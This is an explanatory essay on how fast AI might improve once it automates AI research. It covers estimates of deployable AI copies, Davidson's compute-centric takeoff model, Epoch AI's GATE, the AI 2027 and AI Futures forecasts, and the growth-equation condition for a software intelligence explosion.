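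The figure of 10 tokens a second comes from Davidson, who defines expert-level AI as AI whose every token is worth a tenth of a second of an expert's thought. He estimated in 2023 that OpenAI could run GPT-4 on about 300,000 tasks at once. He then imagined two further generations, each with ten times as many parameters and ten times as much training data. Each generation would need a hundred times as much compute to train but only ten times as much to produce a token, so the number of copies would rise tenfold, to 3 million and then 30 million. That is 100,000 times the size of a workforce of a few hundred human researchers.

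Several of these assumptions are generous. A running model produces tokens one after another, so the chips spend much of their time fetching data from memory. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* assumes chips reach only 5% to 30% of their peak speed. The same article finds that GPT-5 used between 100,000 and a million tokens on METR tasks that take a person an hour, which is more than the 36,000 tokens produced in an hour at 10 tokens a second.

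Long tasks reduce the number further, because for each new token the model has to consult a stored record of everything it has read. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that the world's stock of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, running a large open model, could produce 20 billion tokens a second when each request includes 8,000 tokens of input, 6 billion with 25,000 and 500 million with 128,000.

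A developer also needs chips for customers, experiments and the next training run. In one of Davidson's examples, the developer uses a tenth of its training compute to run AI researchers. But AI can work 168 hours a week, compared with a person's 40. The table applies these corrections one after another, using illustrative values where the sources give a range.

| Assumption changed | Effect on the count | Equivalent full-time workers |
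|---|---|---|
| None | | 5.8 million |
| Chips are a quarter as efficient as in training | ÷ 4 | 1.4 million |
| An hour of human work takes 300,000 tokens | ÷ 8.3 | 170,000 |
| Each request has 25,000 tokens of input, not 8,000 | ÷ 3.3 | 52,000 |
| Only a tenth of the chips run AI researchers | ÷ 10 | 5,200 |
| The AI works 168 hours a week, not 40 | × 4.2 | 22,000 |

With 128,000 tokens of input, the final figure falls to about 1,800. These corrections partly overlap because fetching data from memory is one reason for the low efficiency. For a company with 300 researchers, the ideal calculation gives 19,000 times as many AI workers as people, while the corrected ones give about 70 times as many, or 6 times with 128,000 tokens of input.

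Toby Ord's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) adds that the first human-level models will have less impact if they need a lot of computation for each task. If every copy needs a hundred times as much computation, the developer can run only a hundredth as many. But *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, a technical report from the Centre for the Governance of AI, notes that developers can also use the extra computation during training. The model's lengthy work then becomes training data, which could teach a later model to do equally well with less computation.

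A developer may also own many more chips than it used for one training run. Epoch AI used OpenAI's total inference capacity and ChatGPT's usage to estimate in 2025 that the company could deploy about 7 million "digital workers", with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. These would match people only on tasks that GPT-5 could already do. Training hardware seems able to run many copies of a model, but the number is uncertain by a factor of hundreds.

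### A smooth change across a threshold

In December 1942 Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago started the first nuclear reactor, a pile of graphite and uranium built up in layers. When a uranium nucleus splits, it releases neutrons that can split other nuclei. The multiplication factor, *k*, is the average number of further splits that each split causes. Each added layer raised *k* slightly, as did pulling out the control rods, which absorbed neutrons.

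A chain reaction dies out if its multiplication factor, *k*, is below 1 and keeps growing if *k* is above 1. At *k* = 0.999, the number of splits falls to about one 22,000th of its starting value after 10,000 generations. At *k* = 1.001, it grows about 22,000-fold over as many generations. A smooth rise of only 0.002 in *k* therefore turns a reaction that dies out into one that keeps growing.

How fast the reaction grows after crossing the threshold depends partly on how long each generation takes. In a reactor, a small share of the neutrons appear only after a delay, which gives operators time to respond. AI research could have a similar delay. If each round of research by AI multiplies some measure of its ability by 1.5, six rounds multiply it by about 11. Those six rounds take half a year if each lasts a month, but six years if each requires a year of training and testing.

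Fermi's team also counted neutrons as they built the pile, so they could predict roughly which layer would take it past 1. AI researchers have no equally reliable measure of how close AI is to driving its own improvement.

Many smaller thresholds may also add up to gradual change. Epoch AI estimates that a debugging task costing $50 to $100 in a software engineer's time would cost $1 to $10 with GPT-5, if the model can do it. Each firm may therefore switch abruptly once AI becomes reliable enough for its own work, but thousands of firms will reach that point at different times. The pile is a better comparison for a single developer whose AI improves the next AI than for the economy as a whole.

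### Putting the copies to work on AI

Most of the dispute is about whether copies of an AI could speed up AI research without anything offsetting the gain. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argues that they could in "From AGI to Superintelligence", chapter II of *Situational Awareness*. He describes current progress as "rapid but continuous" and expects that soon after AGI, developers will be able to run the equivalent of perhaps 100 million humans, all of whom could do machine-learning research.

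In a rough calculation quoted by Astral Codex Ten, Davidson estimates how quickly so many researchers could improve AI software. If 20,000 people double its efficiency every two years, one doubling takes 40,000 researcher-years. He assumes the work will be 100 times harder by the time AGI arrives, so a doubling will then take 4 million researcher-years. Divided among 100 million AI researchers, that is about two weeks' work, though Davidson puts it at about a month.

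The result depends heavily on the number of copies. Six million would take eight months, and 22,000 would take about 180 years. The 180-year estimate is too pessimistic, because Davidson's 100 million copies come from a training run 100,000 times larger than the one in the table, and research may not have become that much harder by the time of the smaller run. At today's difficulty, 22,000 AI researchers would need just under two years alone, or about one year working with the 20,000 people.

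The calculation also assumes that 100 million researchers get 100 million times as much done as one. Astral Codex Ten describes the opposing view that a few thousand AI researchers would do all the work possible without a new training run or chip factory, and the rest would have to wait. Davidson told Transformer that limited compute is "the strongest objection" to a software intelligence explosion. Even without that limit, the loop would keep accelerating only if better AI made up for the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

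People in the field expect a much smaller speedup than the growth in labour might suggest. Transformer cites research based on interviews with AI researchers, which estimates that progress could become 2 to 20 times faster. At 20 times the current pace, AI would still make more than a year and a half's worth of today's progress every month.

Davidson doesn't expect the whole workforce to appear at once, because weaker AI will already have sped up research before any system matches an expert. This makes the rise smoother, but it also means the first expert-level model would add less to research than a comparison with today's human staff implies. He acknowledges that companies could choose not to use their AI this way, but he expects the temptation to be strong. He thinks they are more likely to be cautious if they have already made specific, verifiable commitments to pause.

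## Models that estimate takeoff length from compute

Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds AI safety research, uses these arguments to estimate takeoff length in years. He estimates how much more effective compute it takes to train AI that can do all cognitive tasks than AI that can do 20% of them, then divides that by how fast the effective compute of the largest training run grows. In his model, AI speeds up this growth as it takes over more of the research.

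Suppose the distance is a 10,000-fold increase, or four factors of ten. At one factor of ten a year, takeoff lasts four years. If AI speeds up the work so that the four factors take 12, 9, 6 and 3 months, takeoff lasts two and a half years.

### The distance

Davidson took his endpoint from Bio Anchors, a 2020 report in which Ajeya Cotra estimated the compute needed to train something like a human brain. His median estimate is 10³⁶ FLOP with 2020 algorithms, whereas the largest training run when he wrote had used about 3×10²⁴. He then guessed from several rough clues how much less compute would be enough for 20% of tasks.

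Davidson used two clues to estimate how much more effective compute AI would need to do all tasks than to do 20% of them. First, he doubted that AI trained with about 10²⁷ FLOP, 300 times as much effective compute as the best systems of the time, could do 20% of tasks. If 10³⁶ FLOP is enough for all tasks, the gap is less than a factor of 10⁹. Second, GPT-3's training run used about 300 times as much compute as GPT-2's. Davidson guessed that AI might need two more improvements of that size to get from 20% to 100%, which would take 90,000 times as much compute, or a factor of about 10⁵.

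Comparing human brains of different sizes gives a smaller estimate of the gap. People whose brains are 10% larger score about 5 IQ points higher on average. If that relationship held far beyond the human range, a brain ten times larger would add about 120 points, which Davidson considers enough to cross the gap. A model ten times larger needs roughly a hundred times as much training compute, so the estimated gap is about two factors of ten in compute.

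Automating only part of a job is also hard, because its tasks depend on each other. AI that can take over a fifth of a job without much reorganisation may already be close to doing all of it. But some tasks may require training on problems that take months rather than seconds, and that alone could multiply the compute needed by more than 100,000.

Davidson settled on a gap of four orders of magnitude, with anything from one to eight plausible. In his central case, AI can therefore do 20% of tasks at 10³² FLOP and all of them at 10³⁶. He acknowledges that the brain comparison probably gives too small a gap, because it puts all ability on one scale. If AI is far better than people at some tasks and far worse at others, it could do 20% of tasks with far less compute than it needs to do all of them.

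### The speed

Effective compute in the largest run is the product of algorithmic efficiency, computation per dollar and dollars spent. Davidson splits the spending into the world's total spending on computation and the share that goes to that run. He expects investment to speed up at what he calls "wake-up", when AI can do about 6% of tasks and its value has become obvious.

| Input | Growth after wake-up | What Davidson based it on |
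|---|---|---|
| World spending on computation | doubles every 3 years | chip revenue, the time it takes to build a chip factory, wartime munitions |
| Share of the world's AI chips in the largest run | two- to threefold a year, up to a ceiling | how small the share was |
| Computation per dollar | doubles every 3 years, then faster | 5 doublings per doubling of cumulative research spending |
| Algorithmic efficiency | doubles every 2.2 years | 1.25 doublings per doubling of cumulative research spending |

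The second row gives a range because Davidson's figures are inconsistent. He writes that the share triples each year, but the growth rate he gives means it doubles, and his totals match doubling.

Hardware improves slowly at first in the model because progress depends on all past research, not just this year's. If growth in annual spending on chip research jumps from 5% to 17% a year, the cumulative total takes about eight years to start growing by 10% a year.

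Together the inputs add about 0.7 factors of ten a year while the share of chips is rising and about 0.4 afterwards. If the rising share supplies one of the four factors of ten, the other inputs have to supply three at 0.4 a year, which takes about eight years. Davidson gets twelve years when he includes more of the delays in turning money into progress. Takeoff would last that long if nobody put the new systems to work.

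### What partial automation adds

Suppose AI automates half of the tasks in a research field. The people who did them move to the other half, so each remaining task gets twice as many people. If AI at least keeps up with this increase on its half, total output doubles. AI can also get far more done on its half than people did, but the gain is limited because the remaining human tasks become the bottleneck.

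Davidson uses a standard economic formula for this. When AI has automated a share *x* of the tasks, output rises by a factor of between

1/(1 − *x*) and 1/(1 − *x*)³.

Automating 20% of the tasks multiplies output by 1.25 to 2, automating 50% by 2 to 8, and automating 75% by 4 to 64. The lower value in each range applies when AI only keeps pace, and the upper value, roughly the cube of the lower, applies when AI labour is unlimited. The exponent of 3 depends on how much the remaining tasks slow down the rest. Davidson chose it from economic evidence that he considers only weakly relevant.

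He applies the formula to chip research, algorithm research and the whole economy, whose growth pays for larger training runs. In each case he also includes an input that neither people nor AI can replace, such as laboratory equipment in chip research and computing power for experiments in algorithm research.

In his simulations, automation shortens takeoff by a factor of about 2.5, which a simple calculation can explain. Let *u* be the share of tasks that AI can't yet do. If *u* falls at a constant rate of 1 per unit of time, it takes 0.8 units to go from 80% to zero. If research instead runs 1/*u* times as fast, as in the lower formula, each small step takes *u* times as long. Adding up the steps gives 0.8²/2 = 0.32 units, and 0.8 ÷ 0.32 = 2.5, so the twelve years become about five.

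### The probabilities

The five-year result uses the central value of every parameter. Davidson also ran 10,000 simulations with parameters drawn from ranges, and their median was about three years. The median was shorter partly because he excluded combinations implying that AI could already do much of the economy's work, which reduced the median gap to 3.3 factors of ten. He also allowed for AI research being easier to automate than other work.

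| Chance that takeoff is shorter | Simulations: all tasks | Simulations: AI R&D tasks | Davidson's own view: all tasks | Davidson's own view: AI R&D tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.8 years | 1.6 years | 0.3 years | 1 year |
| 50% | 2.9 years | 4.3 years | 3 years | 5 years |
| 80% | 7.6 years | 9.6 years | 10 years | 12 years |
| 90% | 12.5 years | 14.6 years | 20 years | 25 years |

All of these figures assume that AGI arrives by 2100. Davidson's own distribution is wider than the simulated one in both directions. He gives short takeoffs more weight because progress might jump, and he sees about a 6% chance of a jump of more than ten years' progress near the human level. He also gives long takeoffs more weight because the model leaves out delays in collecting data, deploying AI and moving people to new work.

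Takeoff is longer in the columns for AI R&D because the count starts earlier, when AI is speeding up progress less. Suppose that, at every level of automation, automating AI research needs a tenth of the compute that automating the whole economy does. Suppose also that successive tenfold increases in compute, starting from 10³¹ FLOP, take 15, 12, 9, 6 and 3 months. Automating the economy's tasks then takes 30 months, from 10³² to 10³⁶ FLOP, while automating AI research takes 42 months, from 10³¹ to 10³⁵ FLOP.

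### What moves the result

The compute needed for AGI has the largest effect on takeoff length, followed by the size of the gap. The next largest effects come from how much research speeds up when more researchers work at once and how much algorithms improve for a given amount of research. The last factor also determines whether a software feedback loop can keep accelerating by itself.

When Davidson lowered the median requirement for AGI from about 10³⁶ to 10³¹ FLOP, the median takeoff shortened from 2.9 to 1.7 years. A lower requirement leaves less room for a wide gap. The largest training run also still uses only a small share of the world's chips when takeoff begins, so a developer can cross much of the gap just by using more of them.

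If the endpoint stays at 10³⁶ FLOP, a wider gap makes takeoff longer but brings AGI sooner. AI can do 20% of tasks with less compute, so takeoff starts earlier and AI helps with more of the research leading to AGI. This is a numerical version of Christiano's claim that a gradual takeoff changes the world earlier.

Davidson also uses the model to argue against a takeoff that lasts decades. AI that adds trillions of dollars to output would attract huge investment and speed up research, so the largest training run would grow quickly. With that growth, getting from there to AI that can do everything would take decades only if AGI were extremely hard to build. The argument is persuasive if money can buy progress at roughly the rates in his table, but much weaker if some other input is scarce.

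Astral Codex Ten found that most changes to a single parameter in the online version moved the dates without removing the late acceleration. The two that removed it were making additional researchers nearly useless and making the tasks AI can't do hold up everything else. Davidson's full set of conservative values also removed it, even with those two parameters returned to their usual settings.

The same post raises a more general worry about models with dozens of adjustable parameters. A forecaster who gets a strange result may keep revising the inputs until the output matches what people in the field already believe. According to the post, this is a bigger concern for Davidson's median AGI date of 2043 than for his takeoff length, because there was no common opinion about takeoff length for him to match.

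### Whether one number can stand for capability

Davidson measures both the distance and the speed in effective compute, so his method requires placing a given system on that scale. Training Grok 4 used about 5×10²⁶ FLOP in 2025. To compare that figure with his values, we have to multiply it by the gain in algorithmic efficiency from 2020 to 2025.

| Assumed algorithmic progress | Gain in five years | Grok 4 in 2020-equivalent FLOP |
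|---|---|---|
| Doubling every 2.5 years (Davidson's starting rate) | 4 times | 2×10²⁷ |
| 3 times a year | 243 times | 1×10²⁹ |
| 10 times a year | 100,000 times | 5×10³¹ |

AI in 2025 was almost five factors of ten of compute short of being able to do 20% of tasks according to the first row, but nearly there according to the last. The difference between those rows is larger than the whole increase in compute that Davidson expects during takeoff, so we can't tell from training compute alone whether takeoff has begun.

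Faster growth in effective compute should also shorten takeoff. With no further speedup from AI, crossing a 10,000-fold gap would take 2.4 years at the 50-fold annual growth implied by Ho's best guess, and 4.4 years at 8-fold growth. This calculation is valid only if the gap and the growth rate include the same kinds of progress. Davidson judged the gap partly by how much better GPT-3 was than GPT-2, while recent efficiency estimates also include gains from later stages of training. If including those gains would also widen the measured gap between two levels of ability, dividing the old gap by the new rate underestimates how long takeoff would last.

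A single scale also combines improvements with different effects. *GATE* (2025), a technical paper from Epoch AI, distinguishes methods that reduce the compute needed for existing abilities from those that make new abilities possible. A method that halves the compute needed to run a model may not let it do any new tasks, while a new design might make new tasks possible without saving any compute.

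Davidson anticipated that a developer could train a smaller model and run it for longer on each task. He estimated that this could shrink the training run needed for full automation by a factor of 10 to 1,000. Reasoning models have since made this trade routine, which supports his case for earlier automation but weakens the link between training compute and what AI can do.

### Whether tasks fall in a fixed order

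In Davidson's model, every task has a fixed compute requirement, and AI takes over the tasks in order of difficulty. The evidence from 2026 doesn't fit a ranking by how difficult the tasks are for humans. Mathematicians and AI systems were solving famous open problems while models were still far worse at using a computer by sight than at programming. Ranking the tasks afterwards by the order in which AI managed them can't predict which task it will manage next.

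Developers can also influence the order by choosing which skills to train. If they focus on AI research, AI might do most of that research before it can do 20% of the economy's work. The wider takeoff would then start late and be short. If they focus on office work instead, it would start earlier and last longer, even with identical progress in algorithms and chips.

Davidson expected AI research to be automated first, partly because a laboratory using its own systems faces fewer regulations and no wary customers. By late 2026, this prediction looked right for programming, and AI was already contributing a little to OpenAI's research. But models were still poor at choosing what to investigate, judging by the evaluations that models had designed for METR.

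Use in the rest of the economy was still small by Davidson's standard. He calculates that AI would have to add about $500 billion a year to world output to have automated 1% of cognitive tasks. The *AI Futures Model* (2025), a forecast by the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, put the revenue of the leading AI companies at about $20 billion at the end of 2025, growing fourfold a year. Another year at that rate would bring it to only about $80 billion. Revenue understates the benefit to customers, and it measures what firms have adopted instead of what AI could do. The record therefore supports Davidson's order more clearly for actual use than for ability.

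### Whether brains tell us how much compute AGI needs

Forecasts based on comparisons with the brain have a better record than one might expect. The AI Futures Project points to the computer scientists Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg, who around 2000 used estimates of the brain's computing power to predict AGI in the late 2020s, which was far from a common view at the time. Hans Moravec, who pioneered the method, did less well. He first predicted 2010 and later changed the date to 2040.

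These forecasts are about when AGI will arrive. Even a correct date wouldn't confirm how much more compute AI needs to do 100% of tasks than to do 20%, and only one of Davidson's pieces of evidence about that gap is based on brains.

His inputs are also out of date, because compute and algorithms have both improved faster than he assumed. Soon after the report appeared, Astral Codex Ten observed that his estimate of wake-up in 2034 already seemed too late. According to the AI Futures Project, putting the newer figures into his model brings its median date for AGI to the late 2020s or early 2030s. The model's structure still works with the new figures, but the change in dates shows that the brain-based endpoint determines little without good estimates of growth.

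### GATE and the cost of getting there

Epoch AI's economists kept Davidson's link between compute and automation but changed how investment works. In *GATE*, a gap of Δ factors of ten separates the compute *T* needed for full automation from the level *C*₀ at which automation begins to rise. Between them, the share of tasks that AI can do is

*f* = *f*₀ + (1 − *f*₀) × log₁₀(*C*/*C*₀) ÷ Δ,

where *f*₀ is the share already automated at the start. With Davidson's central values, *f*₀ is 20%, *C*₀ is 10³² and Δ is 4. Each factor of ten then adds 20 percentage points, so AI can do 60% of tasks at 10³⁴ FLOP.

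Davidson based growth rates for investment on past industries. In Epoch AI's *GATE* model (2025), an imaginary planner instead divides the world's output between consumption and investment in chips, research and other capital, to make people as well off as possible over time. *GATE* reports that investment in computing may exceed 10% of world output, about fifty times its level when Epoch announced the model. While automation is under way in the model, the economy grows at 2 to 20 times its usual rate of 3% a year, and even cautious assumptions give enough compute to automate most tasks within two decades.

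With the default settings, the planner immediately puts 20% of world output, nearly $20 trillion a year, into AI. Epoch AI itself calls this unrealistic. Real investors don't know whether the money will pay off, and competing companies don't act as one planner.

Epoch AI later added uncertain investors, research benefits that spill over to competitors, and workers who can't change jobs to *GATE*. These frictions slowed growth, but the model still gave 12% a year once AI had automated 40% of tasks, about as fast as the East Asian economies grew at their peak, and explosive growth near full automation. *GATE* still assumes that AI without a body can replace human labour in every task, which makes growth too fast, and it leaves out technological progress outside AI, which makes growth too slow.

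AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) compares forecasts, including one from Epoch AI, of how much AI will add to annual growth over ten years. The forecasts range from 0.1% to 30%, so it is unwise to take any single growth figure literally. Epoch AI recommends using *GATE* for the general pattern of automation and describes the model's numbers as much less reliable.

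*GATE* is also not an independent check on Davidson for takeoff length. It takes the idea of the gap from him and lets users choose the gap's size, so a run with a small gap gives rapid automation mostly because of the user's choice.

### The AI 2027 forecast

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, follows AI research inside one company rather than the percentage of economic tasks. In Astral Codex Ten's summary, *Introducing AI 2027*, coding agents speed up AI research in 2027, AI passes the human level in the middle of that year, and superintelligence arrives by early 2028. Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) explain the estimates behind the scenario in *Takeoff Forecast*.

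AI 2027's takeoff forecast starts with a superhuman coder, an AI that does the programming in AI research as well as an AI company's best engineer, but faster and in many copies. For each later milestone, the forecast estimates how long people would take to reach it without AI's help and with no increase in training compute. It then divides that time by how much AI speeds up the research.

| Step | Time for people alone | Speedup from AI | Median time with AI |
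|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher | 4 years | 5 rising to 25 times | 4 months |
| Superhuman to superintelligent AI researcher | 19 years | 25 rising to 250 times | 4 months |
| Superintelligent AI researcher to superintelligence in all fields | 95 years | 250 rising to 2,000 times | 2 months |

For the first step, the geometric mean of a 5-fold and a 25-fold speedup is about 11, which reduces 4 years to a little over four months. The median for the whole sequence is about a year, but the 80% interval for superintelligence runs from June 2027 to after 2100. The time people would need for the last step alone ranges from 2.4 years to a million years.

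The speedups depend on judgement and very small surveys. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated the figure of 25 in three ways. The first method multiplied all the separate advantages of a superhuman researcher and gave 417, which they set aside because it felt too high. The second started with people working 30 times as fast, who would have a thirtieth of the compute per hour of work. An extrapolation from informal polls suggests this would cut their progress per hour to 22%, for a net gain of about 7 times. Adjusting for more copies, greater skill and less variety among the copies gave 26. The third method used a survey of five people who had worked at leading AI companies and gave 24.

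The agreement between 26 and 24 is weaker evidence than it seems, because both calculations include the same factor of 2.5 for replacing a typical researcher with one as good as the best. That factor comes from asking eight friends of the authors, and an error in it would shift both estimates in the same direction.

Second Thoughts' *When Decades Become Days* argues that we need more detail about what AI research consists of, because without a list of the activities nobody can tell which abilities AI needs to speed them all up. It also calls a 2,500-fold speedup "colossal". One reply, in Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, is that better researchers get more out of the same compute. The post notes that about half of AI progress since 2020 has come from algorithms. That figure makes some speedup on fixed hardware plausible, but compute was also growing quickly over that period,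 so it is poor evidence for a speedup in the thousands.

### The AI Futures Model

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced both its takeoff forecast and its separate timelines model. The old timelines model did not account for better algorithms becoming harder to find, and a programming error exaggerated how much early AI would help. Correcting these problems and changing other inputs moved the median date for a superhuman coder about three to five years later. The project revised its forecasts again in November 2026.

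The new model estimates the compute needed to fully automate coding by extending METR's time horizons, rather than by comparing AI with the brain. It divides progress into three stages. In the first, AI takes over all the coding in a company's research. In the second, it matches the best people in "research taste", which means choosing promising experiments and learning from the results. In the third, AI does all the research and may become superintelligent.

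Research taste, or skill at choosing experiments, matters because even a company with unlimited programmers would soon run short of compute for experiments. Choosing better experiments would let it learn more from the same chips. Whether research keeps accelerating then depends on whether AI's taste improves faster than new ideas become harder to find.

The model tests this by calculating how long each successive doubling of research speed takes when only taste improves. With the median parameters of the *AI 2027* forecast, each doubling took about 0.7 times as long as the last. In the new median case, each takes about 1.2 times as long. If the first doubling takes four months, ten doublings take 13 months at the older ratio and almost nine years at the new one. Growth in compute shortens the nine-year figure, because the new model, unlike the earlier forecast, allows a company to keep adding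 chips.

Doublings still become faster in 38% of the simulations. With Eli Lifland's parameters, the model gives a 26% chance of going from fully automated coding to superintelligence within a year and a 43% chance within three years. Lifland raises these to 30% and 60% in his own forecast, mainly because the model leaves out AI's effect on chip design, chip production and the wider economy. These probabilities aren't directly comparable with Davidson's, since his takeoff begins when AI can do 20% of the economy's tasks and ends before superintelligence.

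METR's horizons are an uncertain basis for the first stage. Kokotajlo doesn't know whether fully automated coding corresponds to a horizon of one month or a hundred years, both far beyond what METR's tasks could measure at the time. There is even less data for the later stages. He trusts the model less for takeoff than for timelines, and thinks disagreements about how to model takeoff currently matter more than better measurements of its parameters.

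## When AI that does AI research keeps accelerating

The AI Futures Model depends on whether AI gets better at research faster than new ideas get harder to find. Bostrom had already put this comparison in the form of a ratio in *Superintelligence*:

rate of improvement = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance.

Optimisation power is the amount of skilled effort that goes into improving a system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. While people do the work, optimisation power depends on how many people a developer can hire. Once AI does it, each improvement adds to the effort available for the next one. Progress speeds up if optimisation power grows faster than recalcitrance and slows down if it grows more slowly.

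Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, illustrates this with an example. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers contain enough ideas to double software efficiency. After two months, the same chips can run two AI researchers. If each doubling takes three times as many papers as the last, the two researchers need three months to write the next six papers, and then four researchers need four and a half months to write another 18. Progress slows even though the workforce keeps doubling. If each doubling takes only one and a half times as many papers as the last, the doublings take 2, 1.5 and 1.125 months and keep getting shorter. If each doubling takes exactly twice as many papers as the last, the pace stays constant, because the workforce doubles too.

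### The growth equation

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, and Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, both start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

growth rate of *A* = *k* × *L*^λ × *A*^(−β).

Here *A* is software efficiency (how much work of a given quality the same chips can do), *L* is research effort and *k* is a constant. The exponent λ is at most 1 and allows for duplication, since people working on the same problem at the same time often find the same things. If λ is 0.5, a developer needs four times as many researchers to double the rate of progress. The positive exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as software improves. *L*^λ corresponds to Bostrom's optimisation power, and *A*^β to recalcitrance.

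With a fixed human workforce, growth slows down as *A* rises. Now suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of hardware *C*. Software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips do twice as much research, so *L* equals *C* × *A*, and the equation becomes

growth rate of *A* = *k* × *C*^λ × *A*^(λ − β).

If λ is larger than β, each improvement raises the growth rate, and progress accelerates. If λ is smaller, each improvement lowers it. The condition for a software intelligence explosion is therefore that

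*r* = λ/β

is greater than 1. The same *r* tells us how many times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If *r* is 2, doing as much research again as in all previous years makes software four times as efficient.

### Three values of *r*

Suppose the first doubling after full automation takes 30 days and no effort is wasted on duplication (λ = 1). Each later doubling takes 2^(1/*r* − 1) times as long as the one before. That factor is 1.35 when *r* is 0.7, 1 when *r* is 1, and 0.79 when *r* is 1.5.

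| Doubling | *r* = 0.7 | *r* = 1 | *r* = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 30 days | 30 days | 30 days |
| Second | 40 days | 30 days | 24 days |
| Third | 54 days | 30 days | 19 days |
| Fourth | 73 days | 30 days | 15 days |
| Fifth | 98 days | 30 days | 12 days |
| Tenth | 435 days | 30 days | 4 days |
| First five together | 296 days | 150 days | 100 days |

Growth is exponential at a constant rate when *r* is exactly 1. When *r* is 1.5, each doubling takes so much less time than the last that infinitely many doublings would take only 145 days in total.

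Duplication makes these changes more gradual. A λ of 0.5 brings the factor closer to 1 for a given *r*, so each doubling takes 0.89 times as long as the last when *r* is 1.5, and 1.16 times as long when *r* is 0.7. By the table's formula, the AI Futures Model's median ratio of 1.2 would correspond to an *r* of about 0.8, and the ratio of 0.7 from the *AI 2027* parameters to an *r* of about 2. The match is loose because the AI Futures Model counts only the doublings of research speed that come from choosing experiments better.

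### A burst without an explosion

Full automation would first add a very large number of AI researchers, whatever the value of *r*. Forethought estimates that software efficiency now doubles about every six months, and its rough guess is that the new researchers could cut the doubling time to a month or two. The value of *r* determines what happens after that.

With *r* at 0.7 and a first doubling that takes 30 days, AI systems that can already do all AI research improve software about 47-fold in the first year, 4-fold in the second and 2.4-fold in the third. At today's pace, software doubles about every six months, a 4-fold gain a year, so progress is back to roughly that pace by the second year. But the first year brings nearly three years' worth of software progress at today's pace, with no new chips. Forethought calls this case a "fizzle" and notes that the first year's gain may be similar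 to what the best AI systems now gain in a year from software and hardware together.

The burst lasts much longer as *r* approaches 1. If *r* is 0.5, the doubling time returns to six months after five months, when software is 6 times as efficient as at the start. If *r* is 0.7, this takes 14 months, and software becomes 65 times as efficient. If *r* is 0.9, it takes about five years, and software would become ten million times as efficient if nothing else intervened. In the first months, people could hardly tell whether *r* was above or below 1. After half a year, software would be 36 times as efficient with an *r* of 0.9 and 165 times as efficient with an *r* of 1.1.

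These figures are calculated as if the whole workforce appeared at once, but partial automation would make the start less abrupt. Even so, takeoff would not necessarily be slow if *r* were below 1.

### What the equation idealises

The equation treats all research effort as interchangeable. Tadepalli objects that, on this view, some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Many copies of a mediocre AI would likewise equal a few copies of an excellent one. Ord notes that if *A* measures only efficiency, the equation describes an explosion in the amount of labour, but the AI never becomes more intelligent. A developer could also use its AI researchers to make the AI more intelligent, and presumably would when that helped more than improving efficiency, so Ord regards the efficiency model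 as something of a lower bound.

The equation also leaves out the compute that researchers need for experiments, which may be the most serious omission. It also keeps *r* constant, but *r* will fall towards zero once software makes nearly the best possible use of a given set of chips. Forethought sees no good reason to expect that limit to be just above the level of the first AI that can do all AI research. Humans are presumably only the first species on Earth to become intelligent enough for science, and the first such AI will probably need far more computation to train than a human brain uses while growing up. If *r* falls as software improves, an explosion is more likely if full automation comes early, when more of the possible improvements remain.

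### Why the series doesn't reach infinity

In the equation, ever-shorter doublings reach infinity because improvements feed back instantly. In practice, a developer has to find an improvement, build it into a new system and put that system to work before it can contribute to the next improvement. Ord calls the length of each round the "generation time" and shows that it matters more than the size of each gain.

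Suppose each AI builds a successor whose ability equals its own ability plus the square of that ability. Starting from 2, ability goes to 6, then 42, 1,806 and about 3.3 million. If ability grew continuously under the same rule, it would reach infinity at a fixed date. But if each round takes three months, a year contains only four rounds, each adding a finite amount, so ability is still finite at every date even though it grows faster than any exponential.

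Infinitely many rounds can fit into a finite time only if the rounds shrink toward zero quickly enough. Rounds of ½, ¼, ⅛ of a year and so on would all be over within a year, but rounds of 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ of a year and so on would never end, because their total length grows without bound. In the table's third case, the eighth doubling takes less than a week. If a developer needs at least a week to train and test a new version, doublings can become shorter than that only if each version brings more than one doubling.

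Forethought argues that training time would probably delay an explosion but not prevent it. If training became 30 times more efficient, a developer could cut each run to a third of its length and still have a tenfold gain to use on building a better system. Ord accepts that this could shorten each round of improvement for a while, but thinks the rounds would eventually reach a minimum length. If each round still multiplied ability by the same factor, growth would then become exponential, though still very fast.

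He therefore thinks it plausible that an explosion would have four phases. Progress would start at the human pace, speed up as AI takes over research and the rounds get shorter, continue at a high but steady rate, and then level off near some ceiling. It would accelerate only in the second phase, although much of the total gain might come in the third.

### How large and how long

In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Thomas Houlden (2025) model the size and duration of such an explosion. Its size depends mainly on how far software can improve before it approaches its limits. To estimate this, they interviewed people about how far AI could exceed the efficiency of the human brain, then had others review the answers. One of the two researchers later agreed with a reader that this limit is much more uncertain than the range in their simulations. A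 wider range would give more weight to very dramatic explosions.

The value of *r* affects duration much more than the limit does, at least when *r* is above 1. Tadepalli lists Davidson and Houlden's central value as 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. With an *r* of 1.2 and a first doubling of 30 days, the equation gives a 100,000-fold improvement after about eight months and a ten-billion-fold improvement after about nine, so raising the limit 100,000-fold adds only about a month. With an *r* of 0.7, even the 100,000-fold improvement would take about 33 years. These calculations set no minimum time for each round, and any such minimum would lengthen the eight- and nine-month estimates.

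### Software, chip design and chip production

A developer can also get more AI labour from better chips or more of them. *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, a rough research note by Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), distinguishes three feedback loops. In the software loop, AI finds better algorithms for existing chips. In the chip technology loop, AI designs better chips. In the chip production loop, AI and robots produce more chips.

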